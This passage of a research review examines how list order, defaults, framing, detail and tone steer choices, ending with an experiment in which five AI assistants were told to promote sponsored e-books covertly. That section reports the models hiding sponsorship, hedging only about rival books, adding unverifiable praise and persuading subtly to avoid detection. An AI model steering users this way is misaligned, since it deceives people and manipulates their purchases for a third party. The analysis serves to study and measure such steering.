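A hotel's position in the Expedia list had no detectable effect on whether visitors booked it once they had opened its page. Hotels near the top got more bookings overall only because more people opened their pages. An AI assistant's answer often includes the details that an Expedia visitor would have to click to see, so order may have less influence on users' choices there.

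Ursu also separated the effect of search effort from that of beliefs about quality. Expedia reserved certain places in its list, such as the fifth, for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. Such an advertisement pushes the next hotel down one place without changing which hotels rank above it, so it gives visitors no new reason to think the hotel is worse. Clicks on that hotel still fell, which suggests that visitors were avoiding the effort of looking further rather than reading the order as a recommendation.

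Expedia released only searches with at least one click and included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking, so the results may not apply to people who looked at the list and left.

### Why click records exaggerate the effect of position

Most companies never randomize their rankings, so their records mix the effect of position with the appeal of the options ranked first. Following a single hotel as it moves up and down the list does not separate the two, because a site that adapts its ranking to each visitor will list the hotel first for the people most likely to want it.

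Suppose half of a site's visitors want a beach holiday and half are travelling on business. A seaside hotel would get these invented click rates:

| Visitor | Hotel listed first | Hotel listed lower |
|---|---|---|
| Beach holiday | 15% | 12% |
| Business trip | 7% | 4% |

Suppose 15% of beach visitors choose a hotel when a travel site lists it first and 12% when it is lower down, while the figures for business travellers are 7% and 4%. First place adds 3 points for both groups. But if the site lists the hotel first for beach visitors and lower for business travellers, its records contain only the 15% and the 4%. First place then appears to add 11 points, 8 of which come from the difference between the groups. If the site randomized the order, its records would include all four figures. With equal numbers of each group, the hotel would average 11% in first place and 8% lower down, the correct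 difference of 3 points.

Expedia's data show this bias. Under the site's usual ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click, but the difference in bookings per click disappeared under random order. Ursu also estimated the effect of one place in the list as a cost to the visitor, which averaged $2.64. Estimates from earlier hotel studies, which had no randomly ordered lists, were as high as $35.

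However, Franck and Peitz (2026) point out in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* that sellers adjust their prices and other decisions to the ranking rule a platform uses. Randomizing the order therefore does not reveal everything about a rule, and accounting for sellers' adjustments can even reverse the estimated effect on welfare.

A good order can also help people. In a simulation based on her estimates, Ursu ranked hotels by their expected value to consumers and found an average benefit of $28.69, at least 40% of which came from visitors searching less. Shuffling an assistant's options to keep it neutral would lose some of this benefit, though a list of three phone plans takes little searching in any order.

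### Papers in a weekly email

Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, emails a list of the week's new economics papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In form, this email is the nearest older equivalent to a chatbot's list. It is plain text, with titles and links at the top and abstracts below. In *It's Good to Be First*, Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017) studied 2,110 papers from 104 of these emails. At the time, papers appeared in the order staff finished processing them, and that order had no significant relation to signs of quality such as a highly cited author.

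The paper listed first got 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. These increases are relative, and the change in a paper's share of the total is smaller. In a list of 20 equally attractive papers, each gets 5% of the views. If one paper gets 33% more views, its share rises to about 6.5%, a steering effect of 1.5 percentage points. Subscribers could also open as many papers as they liked, whereas a person choosing a phone plan normally takes only one.

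The citations show that a paper's place in a list can have effects long after people have read the list. As with the hotels, more people looked at the first item, and that alone could explain much of the difference in citations. The difference is therefore not evidence that economists thought better of a paper because it came first.

Expertise did little to reduce the effect, as the first paper still got about 28% more views among subscribers with university addresses. The advantage was larger in lists of more than 20 papers (39%) than in shorter ones (30%). Feenberg and colleagues think skimming explains the pattern best, because views were much higher for the first paper and then declined only slowly. If readers had worked down the list until they found enough to read, views should have declined gradually from the start. The NBER has since begun to randomize the order.

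### When order matters most

Order had its largest effects where people had weak preferences, little information and many options. These conditions often occur together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. In a primary, for example, party labels don't help voters tell the candidates apart, and there are usually more candidates than in a general election. The best evidence on the number of options comes from the local elections and the emails, where that number varied but the type of choice stayed the same. The best evidence on information comes from Texas, where the same ballots included both well-known and obscure contests.

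An answer about three phone plans is short and gives the main facts, so the order of the plans should have a modest effect. But few people are as loyal to a phone plan as many voters are to a party, so users may be more like voters in a primary than in a presidential election.

The 10-point advantage in the invented phone-plan table is therefore large by these standards. It is close to what a candidate gains by moving from last to first on the ballot in an obscure Texas race, and several times the gain in a California primary.

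### Lists that people hear

Being last on a list can also help. In the NBER emails, the last paper got about 16% more views and 23% more downloads than expected from the general decline down the list. Readers who skim may notice both ends and miss the middle. The pattern was only faint in the Californian local ballots, where candidates listed last won 49.0% of the time, slightly below the expected 50.3% but above the 47.7% for those in the middle.

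Late items may do better still when people hear a list, because listeners can't look back at the first option and have just been thinking about the last. The survey researchers Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin argued in 1987 that people are more likely to choose early items in lists they read and late items in lists they hear. The experiments with ballots, hotel pages and emails all used written lists, so their results are a poor guide to voice assistants. An operator who wants to promote an option to listeners might even do better to put it last.

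### Defaults

Defaults have much larger average effects than order. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets from field and laboratory studies, with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-out condition, where people got something unless they declined it, with an opt-in condition, where they got it only if they asked. The average standardised effect was 0.68. In the 38 datasets with yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

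The 27-point figure compares two opposite defaults. The equivalent for phone plans would be comparing "my pick is Birch" with "my pick is Arrow", not with making no pick. If both defaults moved people equally far from what they would choose without one, each would account for about 14 of the 27 points.

In the classic field study of defaults, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea examined a retirement savings plan that employees joined automatically unless they opted out. Jachimowicz and colleagues summarise the result: employees were 50% more likely to participate under automatic enrolment. Many employees also keep the contribution rate and investments their employer preset.

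National organ donation rates differ even more, with rates in the high nineties in countries where people must opt out and far lower rates where they must opt in. But these countries differ in other ways, and an opt-out register includes people who have never thought about the question. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people choose when they read a list and answer it.

Results vary widely across default studies. Of the 58 datasets, 46 show a significant effect in the expected direction, 2 show one in the opposite direction and 10 show no significant effect. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices. Their effects did not differ significantly between field and laboratory studies.

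Two trained raters also judged how far each default seemed to recommend an option, represent the status quo and save people effort. Effects were larger when a default implied an endorsement or looked like the status quo, but saving effort made no detectable difference. That may be because few of the studies varied effort as much as Chile did when it began requiring people to submit a notarized statement, rather than tick a box, to refuse organ donation. The raters also inferred what participants thought from descriptions of the studies. Even after the analysis included all these factors, about 92% of the remaining variation in effects was beyond what chance would explain, compared with 98% at the start.

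These findings suggest that an assistant's "my pick" would have a sizeable effect, because it is an open endorsement and often concerns a purchase. However, Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. The effect may also depend on how long people take to decide. In the experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, a default gave an option a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer.

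### Browser choice screens

Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple's iOS and Google's Android to show many users a list of browsers and ask them to choose one, instead of relying on a default. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) compared use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 other countries. They estimated that, from the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iOS and 12% more on Android than it would have had without the law.

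Much of the gap between the two systems probably comes from how many people saw the choice screen. Apple showed it to existing users of its Safari browser, while Android showed it mainly on new devices. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among the Android users who saw it.

The data cover only Firefox, and a small browser can double its users while gaining very little of the market, so these percentages cannot be converted into steering effects. The data came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and employs two of the paper's authors. Later versions of Apple's choice screen also put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen, while Chrome kept its place there on most Android devices. The iOS result therefore combines the effects of asking people to choose and keeping their choice in view.

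Choice screens do not always achieve much. Mozilla's *Beyond Choice Screens* says that the screens introduced after competition cases against Microsoft in 2009 and Google in 2018 had very limited effects. Mozilla had an interest in stronger measures, but its judgement fits the Android result, where few people initially saw the list.

Mozilla also ran a randomized experiment in which people in Germany, Spain and Poland set up a simulated phone or computer. Its report *Can browser choice screens be effective?* concludes that choice screens can work if they are well designed. But the participants may have been unusually attentive. According to the report's *Annexes 1 to 3* (2023), 51,350 people started the survey and 12,060 completed it, and more than 13,000 were excluded for failing a comprehension test.

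In one version of the experiment, the effects of position and popularity were hard to separate, even with random assignment. The short list contained the four most widely used browsers, followed by one of eight smaller browsers chosen at random (Luca, Hunt and Amlani, 2023). A low share for the bottom slot could mean that people overlook the end of a list, or that few of them wanted a browser they had never heard of.

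## Laboratory experiments on framing, detail and tone

Companies constantly test the wording of their pages but seldom publish the results, so most public evidence on attribute framing, elaboration and tone comes from the laboratory. Researchers there can change one word and keep everything else the same. But participants usually rate a single product or make a hypothetical choice, and their answers don't affect what they actually get.

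### The same figure in opposite words

In the classic example of attribute framing, people rate ground beef higher when its label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, found that the difference was smaller when consumers tasted the meat.

Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which a rating is a weighted average of what the label suggests and what the tongue reports:

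rating = (w<sub>L</sub> × label + w<sub>T</sub> × taste) / (w<sub>L</sub> + w<sub>T</sub>)

Suppose "lean" suggests a 6 on a seven-point scale, "fat" suggests a 4, and the meat tastes like a 5. Before tasting, the ratings differ by 2 points. If taste and label have equal weight, the ratings after tasting are 5.5 and 4.5, a difference of 1 point. If taste has three times the weight of the label, the difference is half a point. By the same reasoning, "drops 3% of calls" should put off a new customer more than someone who has used Arrow for a year. People often ask an assistant about things they have never tried, and the model predicts the largest framing effects in those cases.

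Positive wording on food labels improves people's attitudes to a product, but its average effect on their stated intention to buy it is close to zero. The beef ratings therefore can't be used to estimate how much framing steers choices.

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. In the study's scenario, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 people who have radiation, all survive the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five. Some participants read how many people survived, and others read how many died.

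In a 1986 article, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that 18% of people who read about survival chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths, a steering effect of 26 points. Physicians were no less susceptible than patients. A likely reason is that the difference between 10 deaths and none during treatment seems larger than the difference between 90 survivors and 100.

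Each version described both treatments in the same terms, so an answer can treat its options equally and still steer the choice. The phone plans could show the same effect. If the assistant says that Arrow, Birch and Cedar complete 97%, 98% and 99% of calls, they seem almost equally reliable. Cedar's advantage looks larger if the assistant says that they drop 3%, 2% and 1%, because Cedar drops a third as many calls as Arrow. Using one frame for all three plans prevents the assistant from singling out Arrow, but the user's choice may still depend on which frame it uses.

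### Why risky choices need separate treatment

In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most people (72%) preferred the certain programme. Only 22% preferred it when the same programmes were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die.

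Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, call this risky-choice framing. They distinguish it from attribute framing, which changes how good a single feature looks, and from goal framing, which presents either the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it. An assistant that compares three phone plans by their completed calls is using attribute framing, because the user is not choosing between a certainty and a gamble.

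Positive wording made people favour the safe programme in the disease problem, but in the lung cancer problem it made them favour surgery, the treatment with the greater immediate risk of death. A researcher who averaged the two results as "framing" could conclude that positive wording has little effect on risk-taking, although it had a large effect in each experiment.

Some of a frame's influence seems to come from the order in which people think of reasons. According to query theory, people consider questions such as "why take this?" one at a time and think of more reasons in answer to the first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that the effect of framing on choices fell from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations when experimenters changed that order. These figures cover risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards,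 and choices between options with several attributes, so they do not describe attribute framing alone. They suggest that the reasons an assistant offers first could matter as well as its choice of frame.

### More detail about one option

Support theory predicts that naming the parts of a possibility makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler tested this in 1994 by asking students about causes of death in the United States. One group estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

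Donald Redelmeier and co-authors found a similar effect among physicians in a 1995 experiment. They described a patient with abdominal pain and asked for the probability of each diagnosis on a list. One list named two diagnoses and ended with "none of the above", to which physicians gave a 50% chance. The other list, for the same patient, named three more diagnoses, and physicians gave those three plus "none of the above" a combined 69%. The probability of the original two diagnoses therefore fell from 50% to 31%.

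In both experiments people judged the parts one by one, but a user who reads that a phone plan called Birch "covers video calls, streaming on the train and hotspot use" forms one impression of the plan. Sloman and co-authors asked for one judgement of the whole description. Typical examples left that judgement about the same, and untypical ones could lower it. An assistant's extra details may therefore help an option less than the larger laboratory effects suggest.

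Adding arguments is different from adding examples, because each argument gives a new reason. In an experiment published in 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a new compulsory exam. When the exam would not start for ten years, nine arguments persuaded students more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When it would start the next year and affect the students themselves, nine arguments persuaded them more than three if the arguments were strong, but less if they were weak. Students apparently relied on the number of arguments when they had little at stake, and considered their quality when the exam would affect them.

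Ellen Langer and co-authors found a similar pattern at a university copying machine in 1978. People who asked to go first with five pages succeeded 60% of the time without a reason and 93% of the time when they added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With 20 pages, 24% succeeded with or without the empty reason. Each condition had only about 20 people, and letting someone use a copier differs greatly from choosing a phone plan. Both experiments still suggest that padding works best on people who don't much care about the outcome. A longer description may sway a user picking a $5 phone case more easily than one choosing a knee operation.

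### Caveats on one side

The effect of a caveat depends on whether it is answered. In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised and answered an objection were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while messages that raised it without answering it were slightly less persuasive. An assistant could therefore mention a drawback of every plan and still favour Birch, by writing "Birch costs more than Arrow, but you get three times the data" and mentioning Arrow's small allowance without a reply.

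Adding minor caveats to serious ones can make an option look better. In experiments published in 2017, Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar showed more than 3,000 Americans different versions of drug advertisements. People judged a drug's side effects as less severe overall when the advertisement listed both serious and minor ones than when it listed only the serious ones. They seem to have averaged the risks instead of adding them up. Requiring the same number of caveats for each option would not account for this effect, since "may cause a stroke" is a stronger warning than "may cause a stroke or a dry mouth".

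Danit Ein-Gar and co-authors reported in 2012 that people sometimes liked a product more when they learned of a small defect after hearing good things about it, mainly if they were distracted or making little effort. These results make it hard to predict a caveat's effect from its length, or even from whether it is negative.

### Confident advisers

Confidence is useful evidence when advisers who sound sure are right more often, so researchers have to keep accuracy the same to test the effect of tone alone. Paul Price and Eric Stone did this in 2004 with two imaginary financial advisers who predicted whether stocks would rise. The advisers were right equally often, but one gave more extreme probabilities than the record justified. Participants tended to prefer that overconfident adviser.

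Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. In experiments published in 2018, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave a range or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The results suggest that an assistant could say "Birch has about a 70% chance of meeting your needs" without losing much credibility, but could lose some by saying "I'm not sure, but maybe Birch". If it used the first wording for Birch and the second for Cedar, it would favour Birch even if it had equally good evidence for both.

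An adviser who gains credibility by sounding certain can lose it after a mistake. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and co-authors, people judged two courtroom witnesses, one who was confident about everything and one who was unsure of a detail. The confident witness seemed more credible at first. After both turned out to be wrong about that detail, people found the unsure witness more credible.

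Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found in 2013 that confident but inaccurate advisers got low credibility ratings when people could see how accurate the advisers had been. Confident advisers kept their influence, whether or not they were accurate, when this information cost money or was unavailable, as it often is to users of AI assistants. People were also less interested in paying to check an adviser who sounded confident.

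Most of these experiments compare different advisers, whereas in a list of options, a single adviser usually sounds surer about some options than others. The experiments support the idea that tone affects trust in advice, but they do not measure how many percentage points "a plan you can take with confidence" would add to Birch's share. They also test confidence rather than warmth, so they provide little evidence about friendly descriptions that do not claim certainty.

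### How publication inflates an average

Journals prefer striking results, so published experiments may exaggerate all of these effects. The largest debate about this problem concerns nudges, which are changes in presentation meant to alter behaviour without banning options or changing incentives much. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and, after a correction to the data, reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

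A rough conversion to percentage points makes such effect sizes easier to compare with steering effects. Suppose users' liking for Birch follows a bell curve and half of them would choose it. Raising everyone's liking by 0.43 standard deviations would increase Birch's share to about 67%, a gain of 17 points. An effect of 0.04 would add less than 2 points. The average default effect of 0.68 would add 25 points, close to the 27 points observed for yes-or-no defaults.

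When studies are small and journals publish selectively, the average published effect can be much larger than the true effect. Suppose a wording has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams each test it on two groups of 50 people. Only results above about 0.39 would be statistically significant in the expected direction. If journals publish only those results, about one study in 14 appears in print, and the average effect in those studies is about 0.48. With 5,000 people per group, nearly every study would find a significant effect, and the published average would be close to 0.1.

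In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of how publication bias might distort the results. The table gives standardised effects. For the last column, they used only the most precise estimate from each study that reported several results.

| Type of nudge | Without correction | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates |
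|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels and rewording | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title overstates the overall result. For all nudges together, the corrected data are about equally likely with and without an average effect, and the most precise estimates favour an effect by about three to one. The evidence against an average effect is strong only for information nudges. These are the closest to the wording of an assistant's answer, but they also include nutrition labels and energy reports that compare a household with its neighbours, so their average doesn't estimate the effect of changing "97% completed" to "3% dropped".

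### Why the corrected averages disagree

Nobody can observe the missing studies, so every correction depends on assumptions about them. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied a different model to the same literature and got an average effect of −0.01. A later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, which *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises, found an average effect of 0.27 before correction. One correction changed it to 0.29 and another to 0.004. The second method corrects for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, and it can overcorrect if small studies use stronger nudges.

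Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero averages to an assumption of symmetry. Both reanalyses of the Mertens data assume that the true effects follow a bell curve. Because 91% of the observed effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies that many negative results are missing. But similar data would arise with few missing studies if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. The data alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

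Individual nudges can have effects even if the average effect is zero. Replication Index calculates that the positive effects implied by Maier and colleagues' model average 0.26, or about 10 points on the conversion above. This doesn't prove that nudges usually work as intended, because the positive half of any bell curve centered on zero has a positive average. But the direction matters less for neutrality, because an assistant whose wording drives 10% of users away from Birch is still steering their choices, even if the operator hoped to attract them.

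The sign of an effect can also be arbitrary. *Meaningless Means #1* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2022) discusses an experiment in which people chose dinner from a menu. Putting the vegetarian dishes in their own section reduced orders for those dishes, and the meta-analysis counted this as a nudge that backfired, with an effect of −0.24. The experimenters had expected the reduction, so they could equally have counted it as a success. The separate section also came last, whereas the ordinary menu listed a vegetarian dish first, so the experiment mixed the effect of the heading with the effect of order. A later experiment that counterbalanced the order also found a reduction.

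At the other extreme, the largest effect on food choices was 3.08, from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more. Neither this number nor its average with the menu result predicts what would happen if an assistant reworded a description. Before the correction to their data, Mertens and colleagues estimated that a new nudge could have an effect anywhere from −0.48 to 1.39.

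### Academic trials and government trials

Another way to avoid selective publication is to collect every trial an organisation has run. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this for two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for governments. They compared 126 of the units' trials, which had 23 million participants, to 26 trials from academic journals. The share of people who did what the nudge encouraged rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials.

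The academic trials were much smaller, with 484 people in a typical nudge group compared with 10,006 in the government trials, so a typical one could reliably detect only effects above about 6 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that academic trials without a significant result were only about one-tenth as likely to be published as those with one. Correcting for this reduced the academic average to 3.2 points, with a wide margin of error. In the version published in 2022, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often spoke to people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

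Some of the academic trials were also unsound. In *Meaningless Means #2*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson examine the three largest effects, which all came from a Swedish supermarket where a researcher dressed as an employee talked to shoppers about organic bananas. One message, that organic bananas cost no more than other brands, apparently raised their share of banana sales from 25% to 76%. But the 25% came from the previous week's sales rather than from shoppers assigned at random. DellaVigna and Linos recalculated the academic average without the problematic studies and got 6.4 points.

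The government average may also be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found only suggestive evidence that the units' reports left out some unfavourable results. Every trial was on record, but a team could still choose which outcome to report. The researchers could not tell from the trial plans whether teams had done this.

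Neither average applies directly to an assistant's answer. DellaVigna and Linos excluded laboratory experiments, hypothetical choices and changes to defaults. A typical government trial was meant to get people to do something they might otherwise ignore, such as paying a fine or joining a savings plan. Someone who asks an assistant for a phone plan already intends to choose one, and moving that person from Birch to Cedar may be easier than getting someone to open a letter from the tax office.

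### How far to discount the wording experiments

Studies of framing itself are a better guide to the size of its effect than the average for all nudges. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments in which people judged moral questions with positive or negative wording, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. In a 2014 project, Richard Klein and co-authors repeated the disease problem with 36 groups of participants and reported every result. They found an effect of 0.60, about half the original 1.13.

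Neither result isolates attribute framing, but both suggest that framing effects shrink by about half rather than disappear. Halving the lung cancer result would leave a difference of 13 percentage points. The true effect may be larger, because the original percentages came from 583 people and selective publication inflates large studies less. The effect may be smaller when an assistant describes phone plans, because users see several attributes and few of the differences are as dramatic as death during surgery.

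There is a stronger case for giving less weight to the findings on elaboration and tone. Their effects change direction depending on the quality of the arguments, the kind of caveat and what people know about the adviser's record. Many of the experiments also measured beliefs, ratings or trust rather than choices, so even an exact replication would not show how elaboration and tone affect what users choose.

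## Experiments in which people chose with an AI assistant

Some experiments gave people an AI assistant and recorded what they picked, spent or gave away. There are fewer of these than experiments on ballots, hotel pages and imaginary advisers, but those can only suggest how an assistant's answer would affect a choice. The most detailed experiment with an assistant is the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which varied how hard the assistant promoted certain books.

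### Five ways of promoting a book

The participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. In the four chat groups, people described what they wanted, and the assistant searched the catalogue and showed the five closest matches as a row of cards to swipe through. Software picked one of the five at random as the sponsored book and put it first. Each person in these groups was randomly assigned one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B or Gemini 3 Pro. A fifth group used an ordinary search page that showed ten results at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top. Each of the five groups had about 400 people.

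| Group | What the model had to do | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | No model | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | Leave the catalogue's descriptions unchanged | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | Promote the sponsored book and hide the sponsorship | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | Promote it openly, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
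| Subtle persuasion | Promote it without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as favoured that were sponsored, averaged across people. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

The first three groups took part in January 2026 and the last two in February. Comparisons between ordinary persuasion and its labelled or subtle versions therefore depend on the two waves of recruits being alike. This is plausible, since both waves came from the same recruitment site under the same rules.

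### What first place was worth

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 4.4 percentage points higher in the chat that placed sponsored books first but did not otherwise promote them than on the search page, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because sponsored books came first in both groups, this comparison tests only whether placing them first has more effect in a chat than on a search page, not how much effect it has in either.

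The right benchmark for the effect of first place is the 20% expected by chance. The chat group chose the first book 26.8% of the time, which is 6.8 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 11.2 points). The other four places averaged 18.3% each, so a book did about 8.5 points better in first place than in an average later place. This is close to the 10 points in the invented phone-plan table. Some of this advantage may come from the cards, because people had to swipe to see the later ones, whereas a written answer about three plans shows them all at once.

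The comparison between chat and search is imprecise. Salvi and colleagues chose groups of 400 to detect differences of about 10 points. The ordinary 95% interval around the 4.4-point difference runs from −1.5 to 10.3, and correcting for the ten comparisons they made between groups widens it. The effect of first place is therefore unlikely to be 15 points larger in a chat than on a search page, but it could be 10 points larger, the same, or slightly smaller.

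A smaller difference would have been easy to miss. Suppose the true shares were 25% on the search page and 30% in the chat. The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

With 400 people per group, the chance of detecting a five-point difference is only about 35%. A difference that size would matter to a seller on a platform with millions of users, so a non-significant result is a poor reason to treat placement in a chat as harmless.

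The results for individual models are even less certain. In the placement group, 37.5% of people using Claude Opus 4.5 chose a sponsored book, compared with 21.0% of those using Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235B. Each figure comes from about 80 people, and no difference between models remained significant after correction.

The placement group also provides little evidence of how an assistant writes when it has nothing to sell. According to the paper's supplement, the researchers told these models to ignore sponsorship and to leave the description field empty, on the pretext that the feature did not work yet, so participants saw the catalogue's own text. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in language between sponsored and other books, and interpret this as confirmation that models without a persuasive goal describe products alike. But the models did not write these descriptions, and the sponsored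 books were chosen at random, so any sizeable difference would have been surprising. This part of the experiment shows what happens when a model does not write the descriptions, which is different from asking it to write them neutrally.

### What the persuading models wrote

In the persuasion group, the instructions told the model to push the sponsored book strongly, using whatever strategy would work. They also said that participants had agreed to be deceived, an assurance that may have made the models more likely to comply. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 34.4 percentage points higher than with placement alone. All five models were effective, with shares ranging from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5.

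To find out how the models did this, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven strategies and had three other language models label which ones each description used. A strategy counted as present only if all three models agreed, and the resulting labels closely matched those of two human coders. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each strategy appeared in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of competing books. A negative number means the strategy appeared more often for the competing books.

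| Strategy | Persuasion | Subtle persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Linking the book to the reader's stated tastes | +65 | +33 |
| Caveats, warnings or dampening language | −55 | −38 |
| Flat, minimal description | −42 | −8 |

Superlatives and emotional language were even more lopsided in the persuasion group, at 96 points.

Steering by presentation leaves the facts unchanged, so not all of this effect counts. The persuading models made impressive claims about a book's reception that nobody could check against the catalogue, and made them 43 points more often for sponsored books. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, but also 3 points more common for sponsored books. The 34.4-point effect therefore combines elaboration and tone with some invented claims, and the experiment cannot separate them.

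In the subtle group, the instructions asked the models for descriptions of similar length, to avoid suspicion. The models still wrote 29 more words about the sponsored book, compared with 67 more without that request. People chose sponsored books 20.5 points less often than under open-ended persuasion, but 13.8 points more often than under placement alone. Telling an assistant to keep descriptions about equally long may therefore not produce equal descriptions or remove the effect on choices.

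### Why the hedging result is a correlation

Salvi and colleagues then examined which strategies were associated with readers choosing the sponsored book. Across the 1,207 conversations in the three persuasion groups, the best predictor was uneven hedging, in which the model attached caveats to every rival and none to the sponsored book. The estimated chance of the reader choosing the sponsored book was 20.9 percentage points higher with uneven hedging than when the model treated the books alike. Flat descriptions of the rivals were associated with an increase of 18.9 points, and links to the reader's tastes with an increase of 11.8 points. Superlatives showed no significant association, perhaps because the models used them for nearly every sponsored book, which left little variation to analyse.

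The paper concludes that the models persuaded people more by making the alternatives look worse than by praising the sponsored book. If this is right, it matters for testing assistants, because a tester looking for exaggerated praise would miss a dull description of a rival book. However, the experiment randomized only which group each person joined. The model's hedging came after the person's request, which could have affected both the hedging and the choice.

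Suppose a reader asks for a novel about the Second World War, and the search returns one good match and four books set in other wars. If the good match is sponsored, the model can truthfully write that each of the others is "well told, but set in a different war". The reader chooses the good match, but would have chosen it without the caveats too. If one of the poor matches is sponsored instead, the model has fewer grounds for a caveat about the good match, and the reader is less likely to choose the sponsored book. Across many conversations, hedging about the unsponsored books would then predict whether readers choose the sponsored one, even if the hedging had no effect on their choices.

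The coding rules give a concrete reason for this worry. One of their examples of hedging is a remark that a book takes a dystopian angle instead of describing personal encounters, which is useful information for a reader who asked about personal encounters. Salvi and colleagues call the results partial associations and say they cannot rule out that something about a conversation affected both the strategies and the reader's susceptibility.

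The ranking of the strategies is also unstable. When the analysis included word counts and other measures of language, the figure for hedging fell to 14.2 points and the figure for flat descriptions became the larger, at 17.0. Neither figure was significant after correction for the number of predictors.

A separate analysis of the language alone found that each additional word in the length gap between descriptions of sponsored and rival books was associated with about 0.3 points more success, so a gap of 67 words would correspond to about 20 points. Sponsored descriptions also scored 23 percentile points higher on a measure of confident language, which would correspond to roughly 7 points more success. These are the experiment's closest figures for the effects of elaboration and tone, but they have the same weakness, since a model can write more, and more confidently, about a book that fits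 the request. To estimate either effect properly, researchers would have to randomly assign which books get longer or more confident descriptions.

### Labels and what people noticed

With the warning and the "Sponsored" label, 55.5% of people still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points lower than without them. The difference was not significant (the ordinary 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1). The warning and label may have had no effect, or they may have removed more than a third of the 34.4 points that persuasion added.

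This was a hard test of the label, because the models in the labelled group used almost the same persuasive strategies as those in the unlabelled group, and some presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The experiment did not test a label on a book that the assistant listed first but did not otherwise promote, where the label would have had much less to counteract.

When the assistant used persuasion without a label, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but those who did identified the favoured books with an average accuracy of 80%. Placement alone gave people little to notice, since some book has to come first. About 11% reported bias in the search and chat groups, and their accuracy was 24% and 38% respectively, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

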